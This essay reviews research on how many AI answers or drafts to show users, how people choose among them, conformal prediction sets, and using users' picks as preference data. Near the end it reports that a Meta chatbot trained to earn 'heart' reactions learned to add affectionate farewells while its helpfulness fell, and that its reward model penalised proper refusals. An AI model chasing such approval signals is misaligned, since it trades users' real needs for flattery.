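Few studies vary the number of complete answers that people receive from a chatbot, and fewer still use a current model. In the closest one, Swoopes and colleagues compared giving people one GPT-4 answer with giving them ten. They found no significant difference in workload or trust, but with only 19 participants they could have missed quite a large one. They also didn't test two to nine answers, the range that nearly all real products fall in.

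The workload result is odd because ten answers contain about ten times as much text as one. Participants had up to two minutes for one answer and up to four minutes for ten. Swoopes and colleagues suggest that participants may not have engaged fully with all ten, which seems likely. Users who skim will report little effort however many answers they get, so we can't conclude from a low workload score that ten answers are easy to use. Another version of the interface coloured similar sentences across the ten answers to make them easier to compare, but this made no significant difference either.

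Participants who had asked a factual question weren't really choosing between answers. They checked whether the answers agreed, and several trusted the system more when they did. One said that if the main answer kept coming out the same, they wouldn't even check Google. For a question of fact, then, a second answer can serve as a check on the first, and two or three short ones may be enough for that. (Agreement is a risky sign of truth, since a model can repeat the same mistake.)

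Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to pick the best of 2, 8 or 16 complete AI-generated drone designs. They measured accuracy rather than satisfaction. Each number of designs came with a different design problem, so differences in accuracy could be due to the problem's difficulty rather than the number of designs.

Other recent studies ask people what they want or keep the number of options fixed. *LLMartini* (2025), a study of a tool for comparing and combining answers from several models, reports that 63% of users thought three to five models were enough to compare, though they said it depended on the task. Many of them combined parts of several answers into their own version instead of picking one. The best-of-k calculation leaves out this part of an extra answer's value. If the tenant takes the opening of one email and the deadline of another,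 she can end up with something better than the best single draft.

Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people eight posters at a time, placed at random on the screen. The researchers had scored each poster on a scale from sparse to busy. When the eight covered the whole scale, people chose one of the two middle-scoring posters 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the eight were similar, the figure was 34%, and Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety pushes people towards the middle. That comparison is doubtful, because the similar sets contained four posters from the middle of the scale and the analysis counted only two of them. The 56% figure is more reliable, although people may have chosen moderately busy posters because they look better. If people do lean towards the middle, a tenant who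 is offered a warm, a courteous and a cold email will often choose the courteous one. She would rarely choose the other two, but they might still help her see that the courteous one is a compromise.

Experiments of this kind are also scarce for coding agents, even though Codex lets programmers request up to four attempts. Design guidance can't make up for the missing experiments. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns against too many options because people must evaluate each one, but it gives no number.

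### The best number depends on the outcome

In several studies, the largest number of options tested did best, so those studies can't show where adding more would begin to hurt. A number in the middle of the range did best only for products in Alibaba's messages, phrases in an email, and places recommended by a friend. The best number of phrases also depends on whether the aim is speed, acceptance or a number that feels right.

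| Study | Kind of option | Numbers compared | Outcome | Best number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Products in an unrequested message | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Purchases | 2 |
| Buschek and colleagues | Phrases that pop up in an email | 0, 1, 3, 6 | Writing time | 1, though not significantly faster than 0 or 3 |
| Buschek and colleagues | The same | 1, 3, 6 | Acceptance | 6 for non-native speakers; 3 and 6 about equal for native speakers |
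| Buschek and colleagues | The same | 1, 3, 6 | Rated "just right" | 3 |
| Dang and colleagues | Continuations of a text, on request | 1, 3 | Acceptance and preference | 3, the largest tested |
| Doshi and Hauser | Story ideas, on request | 0, 1, up to 5 | Readers' ratings | Up to 5, with 2.55 requested on average |
| Kim and colleagues | Songs in one imagined list | 3 to 60 | Satisfaction with the list | The largest tested in each study, on weak evidence |
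| Kim and colleagues | Places in one imagined list | 3, 20, 70 | Intention to visit | 70 from ChatGPT, on weak evidence; 20 from a friend |
| Swoopes and colleagues | Complete chatbot answers | 1, 10 | Workload and trust | No significant difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Complete drone designs | 2, 8, 16 | Accuracy | Unclear, since each number had its own problem |

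## When more answers lead to worse decisions

People can be happier with a choice even when they have chosen worse. Suppose a chatbot has two drafts of the tenant's email, and the one it ranks first would turn out better for 70% of the tenants who type her request. If it shows only that draft, 70% of tenants get the better email. If it shows both, unlabelled and in random order, the result depends on how often tenants can tell which draft is better for them. Showing the second draft helps if 80% choose correctly, but if only 60% do, another 10% of all tenants end up with the worse email. Most of them will never find out, because they send only one draft and can't compare the results.

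The second answer therefore helps only if users pick correctly more than 70% of the time. That threshold is lower when the users who need the second draft need it badly. Suppose they gain 10 points from it, while the others lose only 5 by choosing it. If users pick correctly with probability q, the second draft pays off when

0.3 × q × 10 > 0.7 × (1 − q) × 5

which is true for any q above about 54%.

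A user who knows which draft the system ranks first can in principle avoid the loss. Suppose the tenant's own judgement is right 60% of the time, and it favours the second draft. Given the ranking, the second draft is only 39% likely to be the better one, so she should send the first. But she would have to overrule her own impression because of a label, which is hard to do after reading both emails and preferring the second.

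### Measuring whether people chose well

Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study produced better stories with AI ideas but didn't rate them any higher. People can also be satisfied with a tool that misleads them. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose the better delivery vehicle from each of five pairs, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool finished faster and were more satisfied, and they chose about as accurately as the others when the tool's information was reliable. On the last pair, though, the tool tended to confuse a Toyota's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down, and people relied on the wrong figure. The experiment didn't vary the number of answers, but it shows why a satisfaction score can't replace a measure of decision quality.

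The vehicle choice had a right answer because the instructions told people to compare cargo space with length, but most choices between drafts have no right answer. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) uses a test that works for matters of taste. People choose with a search tool, then review every available option in detail, and the researchers count how many switch. In a study of 40 people, adding varied suggestions to the closest matches raised accuracy on this test by up to 78%, with about the same effort.

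The best argument for showing extra options is that they can remind users of preferences they didn't mention. For example, a student may ask only for cheap housing. A tool that shows only the cheapest places will offer her furnished rooms, but a studio five minutes from the university may remind her that she also cares about distance.

The switching test doesn't fully work for the email, because the email's value depends on what the landlord does. Judging the choice by its result has problems too. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a doctor looking at a photo of a patient's skin. If melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, the doctor is right to act on it, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. If missing a melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary test, the doctor may be right to test for it even when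 psoriasis is more likely. Similarly, a tenant can send a sensible email and get a furious reply, so a product team should judge her choice by how such emails usually turn out and how bad the bad outcomes are.

### How much of the gain a real user gets

The best-of-k table gives the gain for an ideal chooser. A real user's gain depends on her picking accuracy, ρ, which is the correlation between how good the candidates look to her and how good they are for her. If both are normally distributed and the candidates are in no particular order,

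gain from choosing = ρ × c × σ

where c is the figure from the best-of-k table and σ is the spread. The draft that looks best is, on average, c standard deviations above the mean in looks. Since looks predict value only imperfectly, its expected value is ρ times as far above the mean. With a spread of 10 points, the gains are:

| Candidates (k) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
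| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 3.1 | −3.1 |

A user with a ρ of 0.2 gains 3.1 points from ten drafts. If her ρ rose to 0.5, she would gain 4.2 points from three drafts. The product might raise her ρ by helping her judge better, for example by pointing out that only one draft sets a deadline.

The last column is for users who tend to prefer options that are bad for them. Suppose a tenant is drawn to the angriest draft of an email to a landlord, and angry emails make landlords stubborn. The tenant tends to do worse with each draft the system adds, because a larger set will usually contain an angrier one.

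A team can estimate ρ by giving people pairs of drafts whose value it already knows and counting how often they pick the better one. For two drafts from the same policy, the chance of picking the better one is 50% plus arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 56% for a ρ of 0.2 and 67% for a ρ of 0.5, while picking correctly 70% of the time takes a ρ of about 0.59.

The table also assumes that ρ stays the same as the list grows, which is doubtful for long texts. A tenant who reads three drafts properly might have a ρ of 0.5, which gives a gain of 4.2 points. If she skims ten instead, her ρ might be 0.25, and her gain would fall to 3.8 points.

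### Why a lower-ranked draft can do harm

When drafts are in no particular order and a user can't tell which are better, the one she picks is as good, on average, as the one she would have received anyway, so she loses only the time spent choosing. If the system has ranked the drafts, the first is better than average, and she can end up with a worse one by choosing another.

Suppose the first draft is worth 5 points more than the second on average, and each draft's value has a spread of 10 points around its average. The first draft is then better 64% of the time, or 76% if its average lead is 10 points. The table shows how much a user gains or loses by seeing both drafts and taking whichever looks better to her, compared with receiving only the first.

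| Picking accuracy (ρ) | No lead | 5-point lead | 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.6 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.5 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −3.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −5.0 |

The better a system is at ranking drafts, the better its users must be at choosing between them before a second draft is worth showing. If a company improves its ranking model but still shows three drafts, its users could make worse decisions than if they saw only one, even though every draft on the screen is as good as before.

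The order of a ranked list can also affect how people feel about it. Listing the best options first gives people the most value for a given amount of searching. However, *Searching Ordered Sets* (Diehl and Zauberman, 2005) found that people who search a lot can rate the experience more highly when the options improve as they go, because they see an upward trend and finish on a good option. Differences in the quality of the options did not fully explain the effect. A product team that chose the order with the highest satisfaction scores might therefore put its best draft last, where a user in a hurry would miss it.

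### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

The most careful experiments on narrowing people's options use questions with one right answer. The system offers a prediction set, a short list that varies in length and contains the right answer with a stated probability.

The usual way to build such a list is conformal prediction. The developer takes, say, 99 questions with known answers and scores each one by subtracting the probability that the model assigned to the right answer from 1. For a 90% guarantee that the list includes the right answer, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If this is 0.85, the list for a new question includes every answer to which the model assigns at least 15%. If the model assigns 96% to "bottle" for a photo, the list has one answer. If it assigns 45% to "bottle", 30% to "candle" and 20% to "bucket", the list has three. The guarantee holds for any model, as long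 as the new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists on 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a prediction set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and people could choose an answer that wasn't listed.

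| Task | Model's top answer is right | Right answer is in the top three | Right answer is in the prediction set | Average size of the prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown lists of three, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Prediction sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, but either one is a reason not to show everyone the same number of answers. People did best when the list contained a single answer.

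In a follow-up on the emotion task, accuracy was 56.9% with somewhat longer prediction sets, averaging 2.77 answers, compared with 59.1% before. With 50 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

On the emotion task, people who saw a list of three answers were right only 55.4% of the time, even though the list contained the right answer 94.4% of the time. They would have been right 67.2% of the time if they had always accepted the model's top answer. The model alone also beat the people it was helping on the name task, but on the object task people beat the model even without help.

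The participants' task was harder than necessary because Cresswell and colleagues didn't tell them which answer the model had scored as most likely. The emotion in a Reddit comment is also debatable, and an answer counted as right if it matched the dataset's label. But users of a product that shows three unranked drafts are in much the same position.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users, an expert who always recognizes the right answer if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. With the three-answer lists from the emotion task, the expert would be right 94% of the time and the guesser 31%. Cresswell and colleagues' participants, at 55%, were closer to the guesser. A longer list helps the expert whenever it adds a right answer that was missing, while the guesser does best with a single answer. To tell whether a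 longer list will help its users, a team needs to know which of the two they resemble.

In a much larger experiment, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photos into 16 categories. These people were also more accurate with a shorter list, as long as it contained the right answer and the photo wasn't very easy.

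Some of these people had to choose from the list, and they were more accurate than those who could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. People who could pick "Other" sometimes found the right answer when the list didn't contain it, but more often they got the answer wrong when the list did. This is a reason for caution about offering "Other" in tasks like sorting photos, where the model was right 85% of the time and unaided people 76%. It isn't a reason to stop the tenant from rejecting every draft, since she knows things about her landlord that the model doesn't.

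### Leaving out the options that people confuse

A longer list contains more wrong options, and some wrong options do much more damage than others. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study this with a mathematical model in which an algorithm picks k options from a larger set and a person chooses one of them. The person has a true ranking of the options but sees it with some error, as the tenant does when she guesses how the recipient will react to an email.

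In one example, Alice chooses among three routes. The first is the best for her, but 10% of the time she wrongly ranks the second above it. She never makes this mistake with the third. Choosing alone, she takes the best route 90% of the time. If a map app shows her only the first and third routes, she always takes the best one. An app with exactly her true preferences would show her the first and second, and she would again take the best route only 90% of the time.

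Alice's errors are unusually neat, but the result doesn't depend on that. Song and colleagues' models include the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures the person's accuracy. With three routes and φ = 1, Alice picks the best one 67% of the time when she chooses from all three, 73% when she sees only the best and second-best, and 84% when she sees only the best and worst.

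Song and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can be more useful when its preferences differ somewhat from the user's, because it then makes different mistakes. But the map app has to include the best route in its list. If Bob prefers the second route, the list that is perfect for Alice leaves it out. The algorithm with the greatest total benefit always shows the same list, but in some cases only a partly random algorithm can make every type of user better off than choosing alone.

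Prediction sets have the same weakness as an app that shares Alice's preferences, because they add answers in order of probability, regardless of which ones people confuse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, which could be three diagnoses. A has a 40% chance of being right, B 35% and C 25%. The doctor easily confuses A with B and A with C, but never B with C.

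| Diagnoses shown | Doctor is right |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A and B | 34% |
| A, B and C | 44% |
| B and C | 60% |

Adding a second diagnosis makes the doctor less accurate, but adding a third makes her more accurate than she was with one. The effect of an extra option depends on which diagnosis it is, so there is no turning point of the kind Zhang and Xu look for. The best list leaves out A, the most likely diagnosis. The doctor can't get A cases right from this list, but she would usually have got them wrong anyway, and she always recognizes B and C when A isn't listed.

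De Toni and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find the best list in every case, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. In their simulations, a simple method that adds the most helpful answer at each step did nearly as well as possible. They based one simulated person on the mistakes real people make with distorted photos. On the most distorted photos, this person was right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best ordinary prediction sets and 87.4% with the simple method's lists. The model alone was right about 79% of the time. Most of the benefit came from having any good short list, and the extra 1.4 points assume that the system has an exact model of its user's mistakes.

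A tool that offers drafts should look for bad ones that users could easily mistake for good ones. An email with an invented legal deadline is more dangerous than an obviously rude one, because a tenant may choose it for sounding authoritative. Fact-checking would remove it. Leaving out the rude email is harder to justify, since some tenants may have good reason to send it.

### What a user can do with a list

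A prediction set can narrow the options, but it doesn't tell the user which is most likely. Suppose a doctor initially gives three diagnoses chances of one-half, one-third and one-sixth, and then sees a 95% prediction set that names only the second and third. Hullman and colleagues point out that she could reasonably respond in several ways. She might keep those two in their original 2:1 ratio, giving them 63% and 32% and leaving 5% for the first. She might treat the two as equally likely. Or she might prepare for whichever would be worse to miss. For someone who wants the best result on average, Hullman and colleagues find no single correct way to use the list.

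The stated probability can also mislead a doctor, because it is an average over many cases. A system's options could include the right answer 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time in the easier four-fifths of cases and only 79% of the time in the hardest fifth, where a doctor most wants help.

People also use the lists in different ways. In an earlier image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, some participants decided on an answer first and then checked whether it was on the list. Others read the list first and considered only those answers. A tenant who has already decided to be firm will get much less from three drafts than a tenant who reads them to find out what she thinks.

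Hullman and colleagues also separate two situations that experiments often mix up. If a person has no information beyond what the model has, letting the model decide should give the best results, which fits what happened with the Reddit comments. If she has information the model lacks, she needs a way to combine it with the model's. A plain list is a poor way to do this because it doesn't show how strong her own evidence must be before she should pick a less likely answer. Giving her an accurate probability for each answer would help.

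The clearest advice is for people who mainly want to avoid disaster. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the best way for them to use a prediction set is to choose the action whose worst listed outcome is least bad. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers cases where each action has its own range of likely outcomes. For the tenant, a cold email might get the heating fixed tomorrow or cost her the lease, while a courteous one might get it fixed this week or be ignored. If losing the flat is much worse than another cold week, the courteous email is the better choice under this rule. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) works out the best decision rule and the best list together, instead of building the list first and leaving the user to decide how to use it.

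This research is still some way from everyday products. *Conformal Policy Control* (March 2026) describes a gap between progress on the methods and their practical impact. Prediction sets also need past cases with known right answers, which exist for photos and diagnoses but not for emails to landlords.

### When disagreement is a useful warning

Extra answers can also help a user who never chooses between them by showing that the model is unreliable, but some users will see differences between the answers as a strength. Some of the people Swoopes and colleagues interviewed compared ten answers to check the model's reliability, and they drew different conclusions. One got the same answer ten times about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and inferred that the model might be using a reliable source or database. All ten answers came from the same model, which had no database to consult.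 Another, who asked about the invention of the light bulb, took differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge, whether or not all the facts in them were true.

Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens if a model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. This happened with their own logic puzzle, where eight of the ten answers began by naming the wrong girl. At that rate, a user who saw three answers would see all three begin with the wrong name 51% of the time, and all three with the right one less than 1% of the time. If users went with the majority, showing them more answers would make them more likely to choose the wrong one.

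Answers from one model aren't independent evidence. Suppose people ask a model yes-or-no questions. On 80% of the questions, the model gives the right answer 95% of the time. On the other 20%, it has learned a common misconception and gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. A user can't tell which kind of question she has asked.

| What the user sees | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One answer | 77% |
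| Three matching answers | 80% |
| Three answers that don't all match (chance for the first one) | 59% |

Agreement among the three answers raises the chance that they are right by only 3 points. If the answers were independent and each had a 77% chance of being right, three matching answers would be right 97% of the time, so a user who treats them as three separate opinions will be far too confident. Agreement is therefore a poor reason to skip checking an answer. Disagreement lowers the chance by 18 points, which is a good reason to check, but it occurs in only about one case in seven.

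A low temperature can also make answers match, whether they are right or wrong. Using a different model for each answer helps only if the models have different misconceptions. Parikh found that models often share even their second choices, which suggests that many share misconceptions too.

A reader can sometimes spot a mistake in a single answer because the answer contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study with 308 participants, describes an answer in which a chatbot says more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. In the study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. A contradiction is therefore a strong sign of a mistake, but a reader who relied on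 contradictions alone would have missed nine of the twelve wrong answers.

Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to a better answer. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which inconsistency in an AI system's explanation affected every secondary measure of how much people relied on the system, but did not affect how often they were right. People may realise that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

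Marking the uncertain parts of an answer may be more useful than showing more answers. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave people a single answer and used colour to mark the parts that might be wrong. People spotted incorrect information much more often and made more accurate decisions.

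## What a user's pick tells the developer

A tenant who sends the wrong email bears the consequences herself, but her choice may also affect other people, because the developer can use it to train the next model. A pick is less useful as training data than it seems, particularly when the user had many answers to choose from.

Preference training uses pairwise comparisons, so when a user picks one of four drafts, the developer usually records that it beat each of the other three. One pick from k answers gives k − 1 comparisons this way. Ranking all k answers gives k(k − 1)/2, since it orders every pair. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, 3,144 picks from four answers became 9,432 comparisons.

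Those picks came from Community Alignment, the dataset of paid raters' choices that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced. Its total of 233,319 comparisons appears to count each pick from four options once, because the typical rater made 67 "comparisons" in 26 conversations and chose two to four times in each. Counting each pick as three pairwise comparisons would give about 700,000, so judging a dataset by its size requires knowing which count it uses.

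A user's pick from k answers gives the developer at most log₂(k) bits of information, however many comparisons the developer splits it into. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A full ranking of the k answers gives at most log₂(k!) bits, where k! is the number of possible orders.

| Answers (k) | Comparisons from a pick | Upper limit for a pick | Comparisons from a ranking | Upper limit for a ranking |
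|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 2 | 1.6 bits | 3 | 2.6 bits |
| 4 | 3 | 2 bits | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| 9 | 8 | 3.2 bits | 36 | 18.5 bits |

A pick among four options gives three comparisons, which together carry at most 2 bits because they all come from one decision. Comparisons in a ranking also overlap. If the tenant ranks the warm email above the courteous one and the courteous one above the cold one, she must also rank the warm one above the cold one.

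Larger sets make more sense for a paid rater than for the tenant. A rater who judges 50-word summaries of a 600-word article reads 700 words to choose between two and 800 to choose among four, so the second bit takes only 100 more words of reading. The tenant wrote the request herself, so she reads only the drafts. Two drafts of 150 words give the developer up to 1 bit for 300 words of her reading. Four give up to 2 bits for 600 words, which is the same rate, and eight give up to 3 bits for 1,200 words, which is a lower rate.

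### From two answers to several

The Bradley–Terry formula covers a choice between two answers. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to any number, using the same scores:

P(answer i is picked) = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

Suppose exp(r) is 5 for the courteous email, 3 for the warm one and 2 for the cold one. Tenants who see all three pick them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. In the model, a tenant ranks the emails by picking the best one, setting it aside and picking again from the rest. The order courteous, warm, cold has a probability of 5/10 × 3/5, or 30%. The order cold, warm, courteous has a probability of 2/10 × 3/8, or 7.5%.

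Under this model, the courteous email gets five picks for every three the warm one gets, whatever else is on the screen. If that is true, splitting picks into pairs doesn't distort the result. But the ratio changes when two options are nearly the same. If a second courteous email with slightly different wording is added, the half of tenants who want to be courteous will divide between the two. Out of 100 tenants, 25 pick each courteous email, 30 pick the warm one and 20 pick the cold one. In the developer's pairs, the warm email now beats each courteous email by 30 to 25, though it would have lost by 50 to 30 without the copy.

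Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness in ordinary Bradley–Terry training, where adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of other answers. One fix is to give less weight to answers that are very similar to others, but this depends on how the developer measures similarity, which is hard to do well for emails.

### What laboratories have collected

In an early OpenAI experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. The researchers offered four to spread the time spent reading each prompt over more options. They fitted the four-way formula directly, so each pick counted as one choice instead of three pairwise comparisons. About 5,000 picks were enough to teach a model a writing style.

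For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting those particular answers at the expense of judging new ones. Each answer in a set of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model trained on the same texts repeatedly.

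The team solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together in training and averaging them. This also took less compute, since nine answers needed nine passes through the reward model instead of 36. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, adds that averaging stops prompts with more answers from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

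Later publications describe smaller sets, often with more detail about each choice:

- Meta collected over a million comparisons between two answers for *Llama 2* (2023).
- For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's raters also marked how strongly they preferred the winner, on four levels. Sometimes they improved the winning answer, which gave a ranking of three: edited, chosen, rejected.
- *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, has three to five people judge each pair.
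- Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four answers from OpenAI models and rate possible reasons for preferring one.

Published work is a poor guide to current practice inside the companies. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the training process, and says that as of 2026 no open model had been released with all of its preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also says that image generators use people's picks for training, so offering four pictures gives Midjourney data as well as serving the user.

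### Comparisons that nobody made

The k − 1 rule holds only if the user read every draft. If 1,000 users each pick one of four drafts, the developer records 3,000 comparisons. But if half of those users read only the first two drafts, two of the three comparisons recorded for each of them involve a draft they never read, so 1,000 of the 3,000 comparisons were never made.

The false comparisons all favour the drafts at the top. Suppose the four drafts are equally good and always appear in the same order. The 500 users who read everything pick each draft 125 times, while the other 500 pick each of the first two 250 times. The first draft gets 375 picks and the third gets 125, so the first seems to beat the third 75% of the time. Position alone gives it a lead of 1.1 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

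People skip text even when they are paid to read it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to follow the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read one or two chatbot answers at a time. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer. On average, the early part of an answer got the most attention.

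Still, paid participants don't seem to ignore whole answers very often. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, in random positions, and then ranked them. The models in the four positions ranked first 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. If half the participants had ignored the last two positions, one of those two would have ranked first about 25% of the time, instead of 53%.

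When people choose between two answers, the order of the answers has little effect on which one they pick. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that people favoured the second by 5.1 percentage points, though better models may have written more of the second answers.

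AI raters are much more biased by position than people are. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, it ranked the model shown first highest 45% of the time and the model shown last highest 7% of the time. A developer who replaces people with an AI rater to avoid careless reading may therefore introduce a larger bias than the one they wanted to remove.

### How far raters agree

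Even people who read every option often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, two contractors comparing the same pair of summaries chose the same one 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 85% on the easiest. If every pair had a right answer and all disagreement came from mistakes, each contractor would be right about 83% of the time, and a pick would carry only about 0.35 bits of information. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which a developer ought to preserve.

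The evidence is mixed on whether people agree less when choosing from larger sets. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way picks, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's researchers later agreed on 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Both rates are a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Contractors found it harder to pick from four options. They agreed with the researchers 38% of the time when judging how positive a text was and 46% of the time when judging summaries. A year later, contractors comparing pairs agreed with researchers 77% of the time. But OpenAI had also begun to work much more closely with its contractors, so the smaller sets may not explain the improvement. The contractors who ranked four to nine answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, a rate similar to that of contractors who judged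 pairs.

Rankings by less closely supervised raters can be much less consistent. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three people each ranked three explanations in 104 tasks. Their average agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two raters put a given pair in the same order only about 58% of the time. The paper attributes the disagreement to differing tastes. Fatigue may also have contributed, since each rater answered about 2,700 questions, 26 per task.

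There is less direct evidence on time and tiredness. Ranking takes more decisions as the set grows. Even the most efficient method can need five either-or decisions to rank four answers and 19 to rank nine. Researchers mostly take precautions against tiredness. For PRISM, the dataset that preceded *PRISM-X*, they told models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep participants from tiring. Nine such answers are about as long as three of the tenant's emails, so a developer should check how long the answers are before treating InstructGPT's nine as a precedent for nine full-length drafts.

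People also disagree with themselves. Participants in *PRISM-X* both ranked the four models and scored them out of 100, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. When they had first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time. When they had called it "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), not far from chance.

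### Users who don't have to answer

A paid rater has to finish the task, and the employer can check her work. A developer has much less control over a user, such as a tenant who wants help with an email. OpenAI's summary study paid contractors by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. Community Alignment's raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, were trained and had to pass attention tests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

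The tenant can ignore the question or click on any answer to dismiss it. Suppose 80% of users prefer draft A to draft B, but 40% of those who answer click at random. The developer then sees A win 68% of the time, and its lead in Bradley–Terry score falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Random clicks shrink the measured preference without reversing it. But if A is always on the right, users who always click on the left-hand answer can make B look like the preferred draft.

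Most users never give explicit feedback. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that people using Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. The team labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise.

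But if the tenant doesn't respond, the developer can't tell why. She may have disliked both drafts or liked both. She may have copied one into her email program and closed the page, or been interrupted while reading. If 5% of Meta's messages had delighted people and one delighted person in 50 had reacted, hearts would also have appeared on 0.1% of messages. For each message with a heart, 49 equally welcome ones would have got the same label as useless messages.

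Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify two problems with learning from clicks, copies and skips. None of these signals definitely shows that a user disliked an answer, and some kinds of answer attract more feedback than others regardless of quality. Their method estimates which of four hidden groups each record belongs to and corrects the training accordingly. I expect the correction to be only as good as that estimate, which is hard to check for users who gave no response.

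The heart reactions that Han and colleagues studied illustrate the second problem. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The reward model also gave lower scores to refusals, including proper ones, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts, the version trained most strongly for them received 28% more. Too much of this training also led models to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and their helpfulness scores fell.

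### What gets picked and what helps later

A tenant who often picks a worse draft over a better one misleads the developer about which drafts are better. Even an accurate pick shows only which draft she preferred before the landlord replied.

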